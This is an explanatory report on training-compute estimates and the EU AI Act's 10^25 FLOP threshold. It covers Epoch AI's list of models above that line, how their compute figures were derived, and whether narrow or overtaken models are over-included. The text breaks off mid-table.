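# What kinds of AI models exceed 10^25 FLOP of training compute

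## The 10^25 FLOP line and the worry about narrow models

Training compute is the total arithmetic that computers perform to train an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication or addition, on the kind of number that computers use to approximate decimals. Since 2023, lawmakers have used this total to decide which AI models are subject to extra legal duties. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

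A compute threshold can cover models that lawmakers did not anticipate. Training a video generator or a model of protein sequences could, in principle, take as much compute as training a leading chatbot. The developer of such a model might then face rules written with chatbots in mind. Whether this happens in practice depends on which models exceed 10^25 FLOP, and judging that requires some idea of where the compute figures come from.

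### Counting the arithmetic

FLOP here always means a total number of operations, like the distance a car has travelled. Chip makers use a nearly identical abbreviation, FLOP/s, for speed. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an Nvidia A100, a common AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second. Running at that speed for a week, it completes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in a week would take about 53,000 of these chips at full speed, and more in practice, because chips in real training runs are well below full speed.

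A shortcut for estimating a language model's training compute uses only the number of parameters, which are the values adjusted during training, and the number of tokens, which are the words and word fragments in the training text. The simplest case is a dense model, which uses every parameter on every token.

Training begins with a forward pass, in which the model processes a token and predicts what comes next. Each parameter multiplies an incoming number, and the result goes into a running sum. That is two operations per parameter, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N per token. The training software then compares the prediction with the real text and works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change. This backward pass costs about 4N, because at each layer the software makes two calculations of the same size as the forward one: how the error depends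 on the layer's parameters, and how it depends on the layer's inputs. Together the passes come to 6N per token. Over D tokens of training text:

Training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, is a good model to try this on because Meta published both inputs. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

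That is nearly four times the EU's line. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compared this figure with a more detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. (The study shares a title and one author, Lennart Heim, with the earlier paper.) The shortcut leaves out most of the computation for attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the others, and that computation grows with the length of the text. The omission hardly matters for Llama, which was trained mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens, but it would matter more for a model trained mainly on very long documents.

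By the same formula, a dense model the size of Llama 3.1 405B crosses 10^25 FLOP after about 4.1 trillion training tokens, while one with 70 billion parameters would need about 24 trillion.

A second method estimates training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the top speed of each chip, the length of the training run, and the share of top speed achieved. Meta trained Llama on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a top speed close to 10^15 FLOP/s. Erben and colleagues put the usual share for language models at 20% to 60%. Assuming 40%, Llama's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP would take about 67 days, which is within the two to four months they give for a large modern run.

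The two methods do not always agree this well. For 23 models with enough public information to try both, the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, and the gap can reach a factor of two when researchers have to guess some of the inputs. Llama 3.1 405B would still be above the line with an error that large, but a model estimated at 8 × 10^24 FLOP could be on either side.

Outside dense language models, the shortcut needs more care. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, N should count only the parameters in use. Convolutional image models apply the same parameters repeatedly across a picture, so the compute also depends on the picture's size. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is a more extreme case because it learned by playing against itself. Erben and colleagues estimate that choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP,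 while training on that move took about 10^11, so counting only the training step would miss more than 99% of the arithmetic. They argue that the self-play belongs in the total because the program's current state shaped every game and the games would be of little use for training a different model.

There is also some disagreement about which stages of development count. Recital 111, in the AI Act's explanatory preamble, includes pre-training (the first long run on a mass of data), fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, arguing that fine-tuning usually adds about 1% and that other companies often repeat it. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2024. In 2025 Erben and colleagues pointed to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model whose developer used around 20% of its compute after pre-training. They recommend counting everything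 that directly updates the final model's parameters, but would leave out reusable synthetic data, even though the recital includes synthetic data generation. These differences could decide whether a model just below the line counts as over it, but they don't affect a model at four times the line.

### Why compute?

Regulators would like to know what a model can do and how much harm could follow, but nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. Training compute can be estimated much earlier, because a developer has to book the chips and plan the run in advance. Erben and colleagues suggest that a developer would typically know one to three weeks before the final pre-training run starts that the model will cross the 10^25 FLOP line.

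Heim and Koessler add several practical advantages of a compute threshold. A cloud company can check how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design. A developer who cuts compute to escape the rule will generally end up with a weaker model, so there is less to gain from evasion. Because large training runs are expensive, the duties fall mainly on companies that can afford them.

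The main evidence that compute is related to capability comes from scaling laws, the regular relationships researchers have found between training compute and model performance. Among 231 language models in a dataset from the research group Epoch AI, which Erben and colleagues reproduce, those trained with more compute were clearly better at predicting the next token. But compute is only weakly correlated with average scores across many tasks, and it is a poor predictor of performance on any single task. In one experiment that Erben and colleagues cite, extra training that used about 2% as much compute as the original run raised a small model's score on a school mathematics test from 45% to 68%.

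This evidence is about language models, and a scaling law for predicting text gives no reason to think that a video generator trained with 10^25 FLOP has the abilities of a chatbot trained with the same amount of compute. Heim and Koessler accept that some high-compute models may be of little concern and that some low-compute ones may be dangerous. They therefore defend compute as a first filter, followed by closer tests of the model, and don't think it should determine a developer's obligations on its own.

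### What the EU presumes above 10^25

Under Article 51(2) of the AI Act, a general-purpose AI model "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities" when its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. A model that has them counts as a general-purpose model "with systemic risk", and its provider (usually the developer) must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

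The presumption in Article 51(2) applies only to general-purpose models. The Act defines such a model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and the Commission's guidelines explain this test in more detail. A Go program trained with 10^26 FLOP would therefore not be covered, even though it exceeds the threshold. Erben and colleagues show how to count AlphaGo Zero's compute but note that it is not a general-purpose model.

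Providers of general-purpose models can challenge the presumption of systemic risk. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, includes the procedure in Article 52. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. With the notification, it may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the argument insufficient, the classification stands. The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model below the line as having systemic risk.

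These duties are fairly new. The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. Between those dates, the EU amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus on AI". A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the regulation was published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July.

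The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the final text of the amending law, did not change the 10^25 line. Its amendments go from Article 50 to Article 56, skipping Articles 51 and 52. It rewords the definition of "safety component" and adds two definitions on company size, but leaves those of "general-purpose AI model" and "high-impact capabilities" unchanged. The consolidated Act of 27 July 2026 still has 10^25.

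Article 51(3) lets the Commission change the threshold without a new law, using a delegated act (a kind of secondary legislation) to keep up with the technology. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* for the regulatory news service MLex.

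### Three meanings of "not the intended target"

A rule is over-inclusive when it captures models that do not pose the risk it was written for. Heim and Koessler warn that a low compute threshold may be over-inclusive simply because nobody is sure how much risk comes with a given amount of compute. But people who make this complaint can have different models in mind.

A model can be narrow by modality, the kind of data it takes in or produces. For example, a model that generates video from text may be excellent at this but unable to write a computer virus or plan a fraud, however much compute was used to train it. It can still do harm, for instance through deepfakes, but the Act has separate labelling duties for those, which apply at any level of compute.

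A model can also be narrow by domain, the field its developer built it for, such as biology, a game or the oil industry. A model with a narrow domain may still have a broad modality. For example, an industrial model may read and write ordinary prose, as a chatbot does, and its developer may have made it by training a general model further on company documents. Under the approach of Erben and colleagues, the compute used to train the general model would normally count towards the new model too. The new model could then exceed 10^25 FLOP almost entirely because of the general model's training, and it might keep much of that model's general ability. A model with a narrow domain, such as biology, could still be dangerous, in ways that have little to do with the purpose of Article 51.

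The version of the complaint with the most visible backing concerns general models below the frontier, which do everything a leading chatbot does but less well. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the line to 10^26 because 10^25 includes previous-generation models that, in their view, probably pose no systemic risk. They would prefer a line that picks out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, and MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025) reports that experts who helped draft the EU's code of practice for these models also asked for an increase. As reported, the case for moving the line rests on its age and the burden on European companies, not on its effect on video or protein models.

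A model can fall behind the frontier as newer models are released, whereas a narrow model, such as a video generator, stays narrow. Erben and colleagues estimate that training compute for notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that pace, the compute of the leading models grows tenfold relative to any fixed threshold in about a year and a half. In 2025 they could still cite Llama 3.1 405B as a recent frontier-level model, but by late 2026 it was far behind the best. Compute is an imperfect measure of this gap because better training methods let newer models do more with less, so a model can trail the leaders in FLOP and still be close to them in ability.

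The three groups need separate counts because each would call for a different change to the rule. Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would exclude many older chatbots but not a video generator trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, while exempting video generators would not affect the older chatbots. A single total of "unintended" models could be large without including any narrow models, so it would not prove that compute rules cover narrow models. The three counts also cannot be added together, because a video generator built for a single industry could be counted twice. Assessing a narrow model requires both estimating its training compute and checking whether the law regards it as general-purpose. Public databases, especially Epoch AI's, can help with the estimate, but being listed above 10^25 FLOP does not make a model subject to Article 51.

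## Epoch AI's list of models above the line

The best-documented public list of models above 10^25 FLOP comes from the research group Epoch AI, which had identified 33 by mid-2025. Of these, 29 are general language models of the kind behind familiar chatbots, such as GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B. Three are video generators (OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 and Veo 3), and one is Aramco Metabrain, a language model that the Saudi oil company Aramco made for its own industry. Epoch found no models for images, audio, biology or games above 10^25 FLOP.

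The list dates from mid-2025, and developers have released many models since. They often keep their compute totals private, so Epoch AI's researchers had to look for models that might exceed 10^25 FLOP and estimate most of the figures themselves.

### Finding the candidates

Few companies have enough chips for a training run of this size, so Epoch AI started with seven developers that it knew had enough: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. It went through all their recent releases, then looked more briefly at other organisations with models in its database. The resulting list has no Microsoft models but includes five from Anthropic, which was not among the seven.

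The researchers used test scores to find models from less prominent labs. They took three models they believed were above the line (the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra) and noted the lowest score among them on common language tests. These included MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MATH (competition problems). Any other model that scored at least as well became a candidate. The researchers also searched the leaderboards Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, and Stanford University's HELM.

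Epoch AI set a lower bar for considering Chinese models. It considered every model that scored higher on the CompassRank and CompassArena leaderboards than models trained with just under 10^25 FLOP, such as Yi Lightning and Llama 3 70B. It also checked the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share their models.

Searching by score could miss a model trained inefficiently with 10^25 FLOP if it turned out weaker than Inflection-2. Language tests also can't identify models that produce video or protein sequences. For images and video, the researchers examined the leading services one by one, and they searched audio generation, biology and game-playing separately. Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, part of the documentation for its database, rates coverage of recent years as best for language and vision models and probably worse for specialised fields such as audio generation,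 so a large biology model is easier to miss than a large chatbot.

Epoch AI does not count every version of a model. Other developers have made variants of Llama 3.1 405B by training it a little further, and the list has one entry for all of them. This rule is harder to apply when a company does not disclose how it made a model. OpenAI's o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The researchers think OpenAI probably built them on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If that model was GPT-4o itself, three of the 33 entries come from a single large training run.

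### Working out the compute

When a developer has published the number of parameters and the amount of training data, the researchers can use the 6 × N × D shortcut. In its methods guide, *Estimation*, Epoch AI prefers this to the hardware method, which usually requires guessing how much of the chips' top speed the developer achieved. The researchers used the shortcut for seven models on the list: Aramco Metabrain, Doubao-pro, GLM-4, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 4 Behemoth, Nemotron-4 340B and Pangu Ultra. Meta was still training Behemoth at the time, so its figure was preliminary.

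The researchers estimated the training compute of GPT-4, Grok-2 and Grok-3 from hardware and training time. For GPT-4 they relied on second-hand reports, and for the two Grok models partly on statements by xAI and its owner, Elon Musk. The guess about chip speed is usually a minor problem, but other missing details can matter more. For example, the developers of MedBERT, a small medical model, reported training it on one chip for a week but didn't report which number format they used. Epoch AI calculates that the number format could change the estimate by a factor of four.

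A third method estimates compute from the cost of the training run. Dividing that cost by the hourly rental price of a chip gives the number of chip-hours, and the rest of the calculation is the same as in the hardware method. For example, a developer who spent $20 million renting chips at $2 an hour would get 10 million chip-hours. If each chip has a top speed of 10^15 FLOP/s and achieves 40% of it, the run uses about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimated Mistral Large's training compute this way, using the reported cost of training and the prices of Scaleway, a company that rents out chips.

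An estimate based on training cost can only be as precise as the cost figure. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. From this, Epoch AI estimated its compute at between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, a ninefold range, and listed it at 3.4 × 10^25. Even the bottom of the range is just above the EU's line, so the uncertainty makes little difference to whether the model exceeds it.

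Inflection-2.5's place on the list is much less certain. Its developer, Inflection AI, said the model used 40% of GPT-4's training compute. If GPT-4 used an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, Inflection-2.5 used 8.4 × 10^24, which is below the line. But Inflection AI had reported 1.0 × 10^25 for the earlier Inflection-2, and the newer model did better on a range of tests. The researchers therefore assumed that Inflection-2.5 used at least as much compute as Inflection-2, and listed it at exactly 1.0 × 10^25.

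### Estimating compute from test scores

For seven models, the figure comes from benchmark imputation, which means estimating compute from a model's test scores. The seven are Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GLM-4-Plus, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. The method also contributed to the figures for Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Mistral Large 2.

Epoch AI first collected the scores of models whose compute it already knew. For each test, it then fitted an S-shaped curve relating compute to score. Such a curve is flat at the bottom, where models fail nearly every question, steep in the middle, and flat again near a perfect score. In a simple form, with x as the base-10 logarithm of training compute:

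score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(x − b)))

Here b sets the compute at which a model gets half the questions right, and a sets how steep the curve is. Turning the equation around gives the compute that goes with a particular score:

x = b + (1/a) × ln(score / (1 − score))

The researchers did this for every test a model had taken and used the median result.

Suppose, for illustration, that b is 24 and a is 2. A score of 50% then implies 10^24 FLOP, and 57% implies about 1.4 times as much. The same seven-point gain from 88% to 95% roughly triples the estimate, from about 10^25 to about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. A small error in a high score can therefore change the compute estimate a lot, which is why several tests are better than one.

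A more serious difficulty is that training methods keep improving. If the comparison models are older and less efficient, the method overestimates a new model's training compute. The researchers tried to limit this by using only comparison models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. They did not use the method for Gemini 2.0 Pro because it was newer than the other models, so the estimate would probably have been too high. They also left out reasoning models, which use extra compute when answering questions and so may score higher than their training alone would suggest.

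Epoch AI tested the method with leave-one-out cross-validation. The researchers removed a model with known compute from the data, refitted the curves, estimated the model's compute from its scores and compared the estimate with the true figure. They also left out all three Llama models at once, because keeping closely related models in the data might make the test too easy.

| Model left out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Error |
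|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 times too high |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.5 times too low |
| Llama 3 8B (family left out) | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 2.1 times too low |
| Llama 3 70B (family left out) | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 times too high |
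| Llama 3.1 405B (family left out) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 times too high |

On average, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. That is accurate enough to distinguish a model at 10^23 FLOP from one at 10^25, but often too rough to tell whether a model is above or below a fixed line. The method put Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B above 10^25 FLOP, though both are below it. Five of the seven estimates were too high, but seven are too few to show that the method generally overestimates.

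An error of this size would matter for several models on the list. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro are each estimated at 1.6 × 10^25, so both would fall below the line if their true figures were lower by a factor of 2.2. GPT-4 Turbo, at 2.2 × 10^25, would be right on it. If the true figures were lower by a factor of five, GPT-4.5 would be the only one of the seven imputed models still above the line. Other evidence supports including some of these models. The researchers note that Claude 3 Opus is similar to GPT-4 in training compute, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost tens of millions of dollars.

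### The 33 models by type and confidence

Epoch AI gives each estimate one of three confidence labels: high-precision, low-precision or speculative. Sorting the 33 models by type and label gives these totals:

| Type of model | High-precision | Low-precision | Speculative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General language models | 9 | 13 | 7 | 29 |
| Sector-specific language models | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
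| Video generators | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Image, audio, biology and game models | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All models | 9 | 14 | 10 | 33 |

All 23 models with a high-precision or low-precision label are language models, and the estimates for all three video generators are speculative. General models are the large majority whichever estimates are included. The full list has 29 general models and four narrow ones. Without the speculative estimates, the list has 22 general models and one narrow model, Aramco Metabrain. The high-precision estimates cover nine general models and no narrow ones.

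Grouping the models by developer helps to explain the labels. The numbers in brackets are estimates in units of 10^25 FLOP. If a model has no number, the researchers believed it was above the line but gave no estimate.

| Developer | High-precision | Low-precision | Speculative |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | – | GPT-4 (2.1), GPT-4 Turbo (2.2), GPT-4o (3.8), GPT-4.5 (6.4) | GPT-4.1, o1, o3, Sora |
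| Google | – | Gemini 1.0 Ultra (5.0), Gemini 1.5 Pro (1.6) | Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Veo 2, Veo 3 |
| Anthropic | – | Claude 3 Opus (1.6), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (3.6), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (3.4) | Claude Sonnet 4 (5.0), Claude Opus 4 (15) |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B (3.8), Llama 4 Behemoth (5.2) | – | – |
| xAI | Grok-2 (3.0), Grok-3 (46) | – | – |
| Inflection AI | Inflection-2 (1.0) | Inflection-2.5 (1.0) | – |
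| Mistral AI | – | Mistral Large (1.1), Mistral Large 2 (2.1) | – |
| Zhipu AI | GLM-4 (1.2) | GLM-4-Plus (3.6) | – |
| ByteDance | Doubao-pro (2.5) | – | – |
| Nvidia | Nemotron-4 340B (1.8) | – | – |
| Huawei | Pangu Ultra (1.1) | – | – |
| Aramco | – | Aramco Metabrain (1.1) | – |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the 33 models, including all ten labeled speculative. None of their models has a high-precision estimate. The speculative label on the video generators seems to have a lot to do with who made them, since the same companies' newer chatbots have it too.

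The evidence behind "Speculative" estimates varies a lot in strength, however. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the researchers could cite an earlier Google model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, that they had already placed above the line. The estimate for Claude Opus 4 took more steps. They started from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at perhaps 1 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP, supposed that Claude Sonnet 4 might be a scaled-up version of it, and reasoned that Opus 4, as the larger model, had used even more compute. This gave a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the list uses 1.5 × 10^26. If the first estimate is wrong, the later ones probably are too, but only a large error would put Opus 4 below the line. For the video generators, the researchers compared quality with a Meta model just under 10^25 FLOP and considered how much hardware the developers had.

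Many of the 33 models are close to the line. Of the 25 with a compute figure, nine are below 2 × 10^25 FLOP, including Aramco Metabrain, and only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 are above 10^26. The researchers also set aside 22 models that they thought were probably below 10^25 FLOP but could not rule out as being above it.

The labels on the list have no stated margins of error, but the grades in Epoch AI's wider database do. A "confident" record should be within a factor of three of the truth, a "likely" one within a factor of ten and a "speculative" one within a factor of about 31, each with 90% probability. These grades do not correspond exactly to the list's labels. The guide to the database uses GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, whereas the list labels it low-precision. If a low-precision estimate could be off by a factor of ten, any of the 14 models in that group could be below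 the line, because even the largest, GPT-4.5, is estimated at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

### The mix of models above 10^23

Epoch AI also tracks models above 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the EU's line. Training one costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, compared with tens of millions at 10^25, so many more developers can afford it. If narrow models are common at any large scale, they should be easier to find in this group than above 10^25.

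According to *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024), the first two models above 10^23 FLOP were narrow Go-playing programs, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017. The next model at that scale, Google's chatbot Meena, appeared in 2020. Language models then multiplied, and the researchers found no more game-playing models above 10^23 FLOP.

By April 2024, Epoch AI had confirmed 81 models above 10^23 FLOP. Of these, 69 were language models and five were vision-language models, which handle both images and text. The remaining seven, about 9%, learned from audio, images or game data, without text. Another 86 models might have been above 10^23 FLOP, but their developers had published too little to confirm it. Image generation, video generation and robotics made up a larger share of this unconfirmed group. The makers of commercial image and video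 generators often kept their training details private, so the confirmed figures may understate how common narrow models were.

The "language" label also covers some narrow models. Rahman and colleagues applied it to models that predict protein sequences, because the techniques are much the same as for text. They counted Galactica, which its developers trained for both general language and biology tasks, under both headings. A protein-sequence model would be narrow under the EU's definition, even if it is labeled "language" in a database.

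By October 2024 the total had risen to 221, according to Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024). Of these, 198 were language models, this time including 30 vision-language models. The other 23, or about 10%, included models for games, image and video generation, biological sequences and robotics. The overview describes all 221 as having known compute, but it also gives separate counts of 127 confirmed and 94 unconfirmed models, which add up to 221, so the split by type probably includes models whose compute was uncertain.

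Non-language models made up about a tenth of the total in both counts, and the three video generators are also about a tenth of the 33 models above 10^25. The difference is in the variety. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI models by domain* (2025), which draws on the same database, has separate categories above 10^23 for audio, biology, games, image generation, mathematics, robotics, speech and video, among others. Above 10^25, video is the only non-language category left. (The categories can overlap, because Our World in Data's *Number of large-scale AI systems released per year* (2026) counts a model once in every domain it belongs to.)

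The contrast is even greater with the whole database, which includes models of any size. In a student project on the data, *CPSC 573 Final Project*, Malik (2026) counted 375 models with only biology as their domain, about 12% of those with a domain label, and 55 with only video, less than 2%. Biology is thus a large field of AI research whose models mostly use little compute, while video generation is a much smaller field in which a few companies have made very large models. Cost is probably part of the reason, since a company needs to expect many customers before it spends tens of millions of dollars training one specialised model.

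### Additions since mid-2025

Twelve of the 33 models date from the first half of 2025. Eleven are general language models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5, Grok-3, Llama 4 Behemoth, o3 and Pangu Ultra. The twelfth, Veo 3, is a video generator.

The most important addition after that was Grok 4, a general language model that xAI released in July 2025. In September 2026, Epoch AI still described its training run as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 50 times the EU's line.

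There does not appear to be a newer public count of models above 10^25 FLOP broken down by type. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) still gave the June total of "over 30". The documentation for the live database, Epoch AI's *Records*, had counts from late November 2026 of models possibly above 10^23 FLOP, but not above 10^25. The database does record whether some models exceed 10^25 FLOP. Malik lists two columns in one of its files called "Estimated over 1e25 FLOP" and "Maybe over 1e25 FLOP".

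The researchers were able to add few compute estimates in the roughly eight months between Malik's copy of the data, from March 2026, and the latest figures.

| Models in the database | March 2026 | November 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 3,237 | 3,731 | 494 |
| With a training compute figure | 1,379 | 1,429 | 50 |
| Possibly above 10^23 FLOP | 501 | 521 | 20 |
| Frontier models | 137 | 138 | 1 |

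Epoch AI defines a frontier model here as one of the five largest by training compute at the time of its release. Only one more model had that label in November than in March, although the leading developers were busy during that period. The most likely reason is a lack of information, because nobody can rank a model without at least a rough estimate of its training compute. The same gap means there are no firm 2026 additions, of any type, to the list of models above 10^25 FLOP.

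The true number must by now be well above 33. According to Epoch AI, developers announced roughly two models above the line each month during 2024. At that pace, there would be about 70 by the end of 2026, though the pace may well have changed. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts that between 103 and 306 foundation models (general models that developers can adapt to many uses) will be above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

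Forecasts of how many models will exceed a compute threshold have been hard to check so far. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 if past trends continued, with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. Only Grok-3, Grok 4 and, speculatively, Claude Opus 4 have published estimates above that level. Secrecy could account for much of the gap, but developers may also have trained fewer very large models than the trend implied. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the big companies use a lot of compute on experiments to find more efficient training methods. It adds that Grok 4, despite its record amount of training data, was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

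## Inflection-2, Nemotron-4 and Pangu Ultra: general models behind the frontier

The largest group of models that are arguably over-included is general language models that newer ones have overtaken. Of the 25 models on Epoch AI's list with a compute figure, 24 are general, and 18 of those used less than a tenth as much compute as xAI's Grok-3, the largest model on the list. Very few were that far behind when they were released. Most were at or near the frontier when they crossed the 10^25 FLOP threshold, which has not changed as the frontier has advanced.

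### Three overtaken models

Inflection AI, a Californian start-up, announced Inflection-2 in November 2023 as the next model for Pi, its conversational assistant. The company gave the training compute as about 10^25 FLOP, which puts the model almost exactly at the threshold. Inflection AI called it the second most capable language model in the world. On the MMLU test it scored 79.6%, against 86.4% for GPT-4. Google announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra two weeks later, and in March 2024 Inflection AI moved Pi to Inflection-2.5. The same month, Microsoft hired most of the start-up's staff.

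Models trained with much less compute soon did better than Inflection-2. Microsoft's Phi-4, released in December 2024, has 14 billion parameters and trained on about 10 trillion tokens. That took 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, a twelfth of Inflection-2's total. Phi-4 scored 84.8% on MMLU, though the two companies ran the test differently. Larger models also wrote much of Phi-4's training text, and its total excludes the compute they used. Even so, the difference in training compute is very large for models released 13 months apart.

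Nvidia released Nemotron-4 340B in June 2024, mainly as a tool for making other models. Its licence lets developers train models on its answers, and a companion model grades the answers so that developers can keep the good ones. Nemotron has 340 billion parameters and was trained on 9 trillion tokens, which took 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. In Nvidia's own comparison, the base model scored 81.1% on MMLU, slightly above Meta's Llama 3 70B (79.5%) but below Alibaba's Qwen2 72B (84.2%), which had come out a week earlier. Nemotron did better on some other tests, but both models came close to it with much less compute. Llama 3 70B used about a third as much and Qwen2 72B about a sixth, which puts both below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

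Huawei presented Pangu Ultra in April 2025, largely to show that it could train a large model on its own Ascend chips, since US export controls keep Nvidia's best chips out of China. It trained the 135-billion-parameter model on 13.2 trillion tokens, using about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Huawei reported that the model beat Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 2, both of which used more compute, and was competitive with DeepSeek-R1.

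Huawei considered Pangu Ultra comparable to DeepSeek-R1, but only Pangu Ultra exceeds the 10^25 FLOP threshold. DeepSeek built R1 on a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which required about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The extra training that turned it into R1 leaves the total well below 10^25.

Better training methods explain most of this. In its forecasting work, Epoch AI cites estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year. In late 2026, three years after Inflection-2, a developer could match that model with about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP at the slow rate, or about 7 × 10^22 at the fast rate. Both figures are well below the EU's 10^25 threshold.

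### Counting the models that fell behind

By one count, 19 of the 25 models on the list have been overtaken, because they used less than a tenth of the training compute of the largest, Grok-3 (about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP). They are Aramco Metabrain and 18 general models, including GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The other six are Grok-3, Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.5, Llama 4 Behemoth, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

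This count depends heavily on the estimate of Grok-3's training compute. Only 13 models would be below a tenth of Grok-3's compute if it had used 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and 22 would be if it had used 6 × 10^26. The count stays at 19 if the comparison is with Grok 4 instead, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Claude Sonnet 4 are exactly at a tenth of that figure.

A bigger problem is that the comparison ignores when each model was developed. GPT-4 was the most capable model when OpenAI released it in March 2023, but it counts as "behind" here because of a model xAI trained two years later.

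Comparing each model with the largest one known at its own release gives a very different result. Before Grok-3 appeared in February 2025, the largest model on the list was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP. A tenth of that is 5 × 10^24, half the EU's 10^25 threshold, so any model above the threshold used more than a tenth of the largest model's compute. Of the models with a compute figure, only the six released after Grok-3 could fall below a tenth.

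| Model | Announced | Compute (FLOP) | Share of Grok-3's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.4 × 10^25 | 7% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 14% |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | April 2025 | 5.2 × 10^25 | 11% |
| Pangu Ultra | April 2025 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 33% |

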